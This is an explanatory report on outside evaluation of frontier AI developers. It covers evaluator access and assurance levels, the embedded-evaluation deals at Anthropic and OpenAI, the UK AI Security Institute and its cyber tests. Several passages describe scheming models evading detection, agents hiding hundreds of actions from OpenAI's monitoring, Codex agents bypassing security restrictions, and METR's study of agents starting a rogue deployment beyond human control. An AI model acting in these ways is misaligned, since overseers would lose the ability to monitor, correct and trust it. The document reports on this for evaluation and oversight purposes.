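In July, Apollo set out a further argument for examining earlier checkpoints. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure to follow. A half-trained model might have the same goals but conceal them badly. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge in ordinary training, so evaluators have no known case to practise on.

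Final tests are still necessary, because the public gets the final model, which may have changed since an evaluator last saw it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes repeated testing as more sophisticated than testing once. That approach would involve testing when a model in training passes the previous best, after major changes to a released system, and when outside advances might unlock new abilities. Developers can also run tests alongside training, so these need not delay the release.

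### The Access Levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written for developers covered by the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define this in detail. To define it more clearly, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
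| AL1 | Black-box queries, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Outline of training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
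| AL3 | Activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes affect the output), custom training objectives, the filters themselves | Contents of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. It matches these levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

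AL1 is meant as the minimum, but even a prominent evaluation at a leading developer did not meet it. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too short for AL1 regardless of what other access they had. AL2 is described as the state of the art because developers have provided parts of it in separate cases. OpenAI offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes details of their safeguards. The paper does not identify a single evaluation that met all of AL2, though its authors think developers could clearly provide that level of access today.

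For AL3, as of January 2026, they found no public information about outsiders doing a white-box evaluation of a closed model, one whose developer keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire observe training with its tools for studying models' internal workings, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

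### The AI Assurance Levels

The Access Levels describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion and how much the auditor had to accept without verifying to reach it.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that mostly covers one system and relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper calls it the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

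At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take even less for granted, and only AAL-4 rules out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Every audit available today therefore depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

An evaluation could score high on one scale and low on the other. An evaluator with AL3 access to a single model might examine it thoroughly but never learn whether the company monitors its agents, so the evaluator's report would offer little assurance about the company.

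### What short deadlines do to a test

Evaluators given one to three weeks can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They have to rely on tests they already have and standard prompting methods. They usually can't build software suited to the new model, design a new test, or rerun one that failed for technical reasons.

In tests of what a model can do, short access tends to make the model look safer, because a faulty test that evaluators had no time to fix produces the same low score as a model that lacks the skill. Short access can also lead evaluators to report a danger that doesn't exist, because they have less time to repeat a surprising result.

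Time also limits the value of other access. A thousand pages of internal test results are of little use to a team that has four days. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline because evaluators need fewer samples, but richer access usually takes longer to use. A longer window can delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

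### What access costs the developer

A model's weights are its developer's most valuable secret, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Even partial access carries some risk. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and white-box access could help someone reconstruct some of the weights. Someone with malicious intent could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack.

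An evaluator may also unintentionally pass trade secrets to a competitor, since the same few organisations work for several developers. Reuters reports that AI companies worry evaluators inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets short enough to remember. For bulk secrets, the developer can require evaluators to work on the developer's own machines and limit how fast data leaves them. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the connection allows 10 megabytes an hour, copying them would take more than 11 years. But an evaluator can memorize a training trick that fits in two sentences. The main protection there is a confidentiality agreement, which provides for penalties after a leak but can't make the information secret again.

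Giving evaluators records of real use can compromise customers' privacy, because the records may include medical questions or a client's unreleased code. The developer can run the evaluator's searches itself and return only scores or a few examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Both methods protect customers, but the evaluator must trust that the developer searched all the records and that the summary left out nothing important.

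Access also takes up staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, accompany visitors and answer questions, often while they are preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. For security, they suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and access only to what each person's task requires. They also suggest letting evaluators study a model's internals through a remote connection, so the weights never leave the developer's servers.

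Contracts can limit the risk further by restricting evaluators to named models, periods and staff. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does this, according to Infobae. Each restriction also gives the developer more control over where the evaluator looks.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as unpublished test questions. A drawback of Apollo's simplest proposal is that the developer sees the evaluator's tests, because it runs them on its own checkpoints. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise want the security of remote evaluations to protect both sides. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden while programs process it, might eventually help, but they are still cumbersome for very large models.

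Apollo notes that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle clients' most valuable secrets. This is a good argument against the claim that deep access is impossible. The comparison is less reassuring about leaks, because AI evaluators have no licence that they could lose for betraying a client, as financial auditors do.

### One claim at two levels of access

Suppose a developer claims that "this model does not act against instructions during internal deployment". Before release, the model's agents carried out a million tasks for employees. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

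An evaluator with low access gets black-box use of the final checkpoint for one week. It builds 2,000 simulated office tasks, each with some temptation to break a rule, and finds no violations. Using the same calculation as for the 100 failed attempts earlier, it can say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate in its tests is below about 0.15%. A rate of 0.15% would still mean 1,500 violations across a million real tasks.

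Even this assumes that the simulated tasks resemble real work, that the final model behaves like the earlier versions employees used, and that it behaves no better in tests than in real use. The evaluator cannot check the first two assumptions and can barely check the third. It can honestly report only that it found no violations in its own tests.

An evaluator with high access starts by listing every place the model ran, what permissions it had there, and whether its actions reached the company's monitor. Interviews with engineers may reveal an unregistered tool. The evaluator then scans all million records, including the written reasoning, with an automated monitor and reads a sample by hand. To test this monitor, the evaluator plants 50 records of known violations, and the monitor catches 40, or 80%.

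If the monitor finds no real violations, the evaluator can put an upper limit on the expected number, *λ*, by solving

e^(−0.8*λ*) = 0.05

which gives about 3.7. It can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model's behaviour would produce fewer than about four violations in a million tasks, compared with the 1,500 that the low-access test could not rule out.

The improvement depends on the planted violations being as hard to spot as real ones. If the model hides real violations so well that the monitor would catch only 10% of them, the limit rises to about 30. If a tenth of the tasks never reached the monitor, the result does not cover those tasks. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood found such a gap, a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring.

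When the monitor flags a behavior, the evaluator can rerun the checkpoint that produced it, examine the checkpoint's activations, and search the training records for a cause. A single confirmed violation disproves the claim as worded, even if the model's test scores are good.

Apollo Research is attempting a narrower version of this assessment at OpenAI, with a team of six over four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer must be able to claim both that no such attempt occurred during internal deployment and that it would detect subversive reasoning if there were any. Without evidence for the second claim, a search of the records that finds nothing could mean that the model behaved well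 or that it misbehaved without leaving anything for the monitor to find.

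## What may evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see and publish?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to his company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

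Embedded evaluators were the first step of Amodei's plan, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. The later steps were limits on the pace of progress, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. For any such limit, someone must verify that a company has really slowed down. Outsiders can't tell from the products on sale, because a developer's newest models are unreleased. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

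Sam Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

"Employee-like" access may mean opening almost any training record, as a senior safety researcher might, or almost none, as a salesperson at the same company might. The two companies therefore had a lot left to define when they negotiated contracts, and publication was the hardest subject. Both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, knowing how much computing power a company uses for a certain kind of training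 would help both a rival and someone trying to predict the next model's abilities.

On October 14, METR published its own proposal, which called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and METR is so far the only one in this tier.

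Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' network architecture.

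The first two exclusions are easy to defend. The third probably does little harm to most of METR's work, because an evaluator can check whether an agent broke its instructions without knowing how the network is built. But a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down, which would make the model harder to monitor. An evaluator who could not see the design might notice only the effects.

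Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in "narrow", predefined categories, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing what it removed. A company that made unreasonable redactions would therefore risk a public complaint from its evaluator, though readers could not check the complaint against the disputed passage.

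Anthropic also listed four conditions that evaluators of frontier models should meet: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Its arrangement with METR largely meets these conditions, but its other partnerships meet them less well. Anthropic described those partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. SecureBio cannot publish without approval, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says the independence condition rules out, for example, evaluators that own shares in the developer or take its funding. Accenture would not meet that version of the condition, because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work.

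#### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents they can now open. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

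Krell is right if METR's job is to check the whole company. Six people can properly investigate a few well-chosen questions, but they could not watch all the safety practices, incidents and training that Amodei's pledge covered. Sending more would be hard because METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October. The six are already more than 12% of its staff, and teams of the same size at all six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 people.

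### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. It gave each one a separate task and the material for it, whereas Anthropic gave one team broad access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both quote the announcement at length.

- For the first stage of its search for covert subversion, Apollo Research gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that the company's monitors flagged.
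- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), including failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find what they leave out.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

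METR can set its own priorities within the training run, which is valuable because a developer that chose every question could steer an evaluator away from awkward ones. Apollo will examine how training might have encouraged subversion, so it won't have to rely only on what models do in tests.

Goodfire's role looks the least like outside evaluation. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, says it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That could still make the models safer, but work done mainly to help a developer's staff gives the public little independent evidence. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire wanted to remain separate.

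#### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will publish two reports on its four months at OpenAI and list in them the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of OpenAI's summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company had redacted.

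The rule on what OpenAI's staff say is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down training. Apollo could check the monitoring logs and report any gap it found. If the logs no longer existed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a statement. OpenAI could confirm the story or refuse. If it refused, readers would learn that something was missing but not what the engineer had said.

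This rule is defensible, since an evaluator should not publish one person's account as established fact. But by requesting attestation, Apollo also reveals to OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few people knew about the monitor, the company could probably guess who had talked. An employee who worries about this may keep quiet, and then the evaluator won't know where to look.

OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not pre-approved. That lets them reach more staff, but without the privacy METR had proposed.

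#### How far this falls short of Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She compared their position to that of an "employee" who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

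OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Even if both statements are true, the access is still much less than an employee's. *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek, reports that OpenAI can also restrict what Apollo sees for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

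Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, with credible partners, but should say plainly that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI tied the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. Those commitments are much weaker than the pledge, so OpenAI looks better when judged against them. The company calls the work a first phase, and a developer could sensibly start with limited access while it learns what goes wrong. But Altman did not say in September that access would start out limited, and OpenAI has given no date for anything closer to employee-like access.

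### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, between Altman's promise and the agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them say the company objected to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

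Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang did not describe a similar conversation about her own case, but warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

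OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It has not said publicly what else they did.

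Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more secrets or exposing itself to a lawsuit. The former employees may be telling the truth about what OpenAI told them and still have broken a rule. Korbak's account is still troubling, because an employee who briefs evaluators needs to know what he may share, and he says nobody told him which conversation had gone too far.

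The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and OpenAI's staff. They said the firings were already frightening their former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. Korbak and Balesni had feared it would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November agreement with METR suggests it did not pull back, or at least not completely.

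The dismissals probably also affect how employees see the November terms. A list of approved contacts could protect staff by making clear who may talk to evaluators, but it could also discourage everyone else from approaching one, particularly if they have seen OpenAI fire the person whose job was to do so.

### The open letter's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its five minimum conditions on September 18, before either company had announced its terms. Most of the Anthropic column below concerns METR, and much of the OpenAI column concerns Apollo, whose terms are the most detailed.

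| Condition in the letter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | METR takes no fees and writes its own reports. Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Apollo writes its own reports. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Several, but only METR has employee-like access | Four, each with its own task |
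| Openness about methods, access, findings and evidence | No veto. Redactions in set categories, which METR can criticise | No redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Limits on using what staff say |
| Protection from retaliation | None announced | None announced |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Close, but without model architecture | Selected material, approved contacts and no Slack |

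Anthropic comes much closer than OpenAI to the access the AI Evaluator Forum wants. The Forum would allow exceptions only for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties, which doesn't cover Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture. The signatories want "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's list of approved contacts.

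OpenAI does better on variety, because four organisations with different methods will work on its models. But the signatories also want evaluators to say where their conclusions differ. Evaluators can disagree usefully only if they have studied the same question, and these four mostly examine different things. METR and Apollo may overlap somewhat, since both will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed.

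The third condition also includes prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board and a time limit on redaction. The announced terms include neither. A time limit matters because a company can make a report much less useful by reviewing it until the model is obsolete, even if it removes nothing. METR and Redwood finished their pilot at OpenAI on August 11 and published their summary on October 22, ten weeks later.

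Nor has either company announced a guarantee against retaliation, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report could still lose its place.

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and METR's Charles Foster signed the letter in a personal capacity. Their organisations later accepted work at OpenAI on terms that did not meet all the letter's demands. That was probably sensible, because they can learn far more from partial access than from none. It also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have, even when more than a hundred prominent people support their demands.

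Neither arrangement, as announced, gives an evaluator stop authority (the power to halt a test, a training run, internal deployment or a release). Amodei wrote that pacing means allowing enough time for companies to make their models safe "and for third party evaluators to confirm this". That could mean a release should wait for the evaluators' approval, but neither company has announced such a rule. The letter's signatories also left stop authority out of their minimum conditions.

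Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed that Congress make embedded evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. A law could settle some matters that the contracts leave to the companies, including protection for evaluators who publish unfavorable findings.

### What deep access has produced

METR had worked with deep access for months before Anthropic gave it desks, so there is already some evidence of what evaluators can learn from such access.

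#### The Frontier Risk Report

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents that four developers used in their own work could escape human control. It examined what the models could do, whether they were inclined to misbehave, and how well the companies monitored them.

It was plausible, METR concluded, that the agents were capable of starting a small "rogue deployment" and had a motive to do so. In a rogue deployment, agents keep running on their own without people knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. That is METR's opinion of its own work, though it is hard to name another study that covered four developers' unreleased models.

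METR concluded only that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, not that they did. That conclusion depended on what the companies were running internally and how closely they watched it, which nobody could have learned by testing public models. The Hugging Face attack two months later made METR's concern look less speculative, although it happened in a test rather than in ordinary internal work.

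In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found the gap in the company's monitoring and also a possible way for its Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

#### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic

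In its second major study of the year, published on November 5, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Its staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's broader estimate, which covers more kinds of uncertainty, is that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but the increase could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

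METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had earlier reported because it included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models finished training between July and October.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it says this number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. On the simplest reading, the pace rose by 90%, and AI contributed 72 percentage points of that (0.8 × 90). Without AI, it would have risen by about 18%. Researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

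Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. A simple calculation shows why. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

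1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

The split is invented, but it shows that employees could be right about many of their own tasks while the company moved only about twice as fast.

METR also gave reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index could exaggerate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved most at those. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is. The estimate could also understate what is coming, if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

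When METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it had complained that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration. METR now had evidence of one, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) says the size of the acceleration surprised METR's team. That makes it less likely that METR found an acceleration only because it was looking for one.

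METR also published a review of Anthropic's August risk report after reading both the public version and a private one. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access, because even a careful reader of the public report alone would have got the wrong impression.

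METR acknowledges that, because Anthropic redacted parts of its study, the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. This is a particular problem for its forecast, in which METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot check the part METR found hardest to settle.

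Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is good if the redacted passages do explain how to speed up AI research. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which passages had to be removed for safety.

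McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded evaluation that Amodei promised. The study's rules let Anthropic redact any non-public information, while the October terms let it redact only what falls into its predefined categories. How much more METR can publish will depend on whether those categories cover data on computing power and training methods, which Anthropic described in October as commercially sensitive. If they do, METR's next report on acceleration could have many of the same gaps.

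## How does the UK AI Security Institute work, and is it more independent?

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models at public expense. Developers don't pay it, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in private evaluation. But it needs their permission to test a model before release, and it works for a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

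### A research body inside government

The institute began in 2023 as a small team that soon became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. That November it became the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the new body was not a regulator.

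The institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, with a narrower focus. Ministers said it would concentrate on the most serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement, which the defence trade association ADS reprinted in *UK AI Security Institute established*, said a revitalised institute would boost public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy".

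UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Its technical staff is more than twice the size of METR's entire workforce. It can also draw on government expertise that private evaluators lack. For example, the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of AISI's newest hacking test.

Because the institute is part of a department, the government appoints its leaders. In June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain.

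The institute answers to ministers, and through them to Parliament. Its advisory board includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. On October 13, 2026, it gave evidence to MPs on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The government has reorganised its departments this year, but at the end of November the institute's website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

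The institute has no statutory powers of its own, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model or answer questions, or stop a release. It publishes a good deal, but it has no legal right to publish if a minister objects. A future government could merge it with another body or close it without asking Parliament to repeal any law.

### How it gets the models

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. The AI Security Institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Late that year it published the results of two such tests, run jointly with its American counterpart, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

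Memoranda of understanding, which state intentions but are not legally binding, now support this work. The government signed one with Anthropic on the day the institute changed its name, and one with OpenAI in July 2025. Google DeepMind agreed a research memorandum with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft began a partnership in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The institute lists no similar agreement with Meta or xAI, although it may have access to their models without one.

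These relationships can give the institute access to more than a finished model. OpenAI has let it test models with the filters meant to block hacking (cyber classifiers) switched off. A team at the institute has also attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI agents, which is closer to examining the company than testing its product.

The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can run them. In July 2026 the institute reported that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

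#### When access falls short

The institute's own guidance shows how little it could do in the few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, it described three tiers of testing:

| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days to run, one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
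| Standard | Hand-built prompting and attacks, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes studies of how much a model helps people | Several weeks |

The light tests are meant to show which areas need a closer look. If they had found something alarming in Sonnet 4.5, the institute would have had no time to run the standard tests before release.

Outsiders might never learn of a worse case, such as a developer refusing access or offering a model only after launch. The developer would have no duty to announce it, and the institute might prefer not to complain. British MPs heard this autumn that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access, and the state-run institute lacks it too.

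### What it publishes and what it keeps private

The institute publishes methods, software, research papers and results for named models. Many other evaluators use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing and now appears regularly.

When the institute finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards, it usually gives the details to the developer instead of publishing them immediately, because publication would help criminals. The developer can then fix the weakness before release. But outsiders usually cannot see what the institute recommended, whether the developer did it, or whether the fix worked.

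Secrecy also protects companies from comparison. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system tested could still be bypassed and that protection varied between companies. The time needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. But the department did not name the companies with the best or worst safeguards, which a customer would want to know. It also said the report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

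The public is often the last to learn the institute's test results. In late 2026 the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. It had spent five months building the network and expected that no model released that year would be able to break in. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested a pre-release version but published the results on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale. The prime minister had seen the results before a speech on November 30, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*.

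The institute was candid about the test's weaknesses. It disclosed that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It also said the network had automated protection but no human defenders. When its tests in July reached the live internet and affected real people, it published an *Incident Report*.

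### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and the AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that month. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text, much as people do in hacking competitions. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

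The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole network, which requires the model to chain many steps together. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

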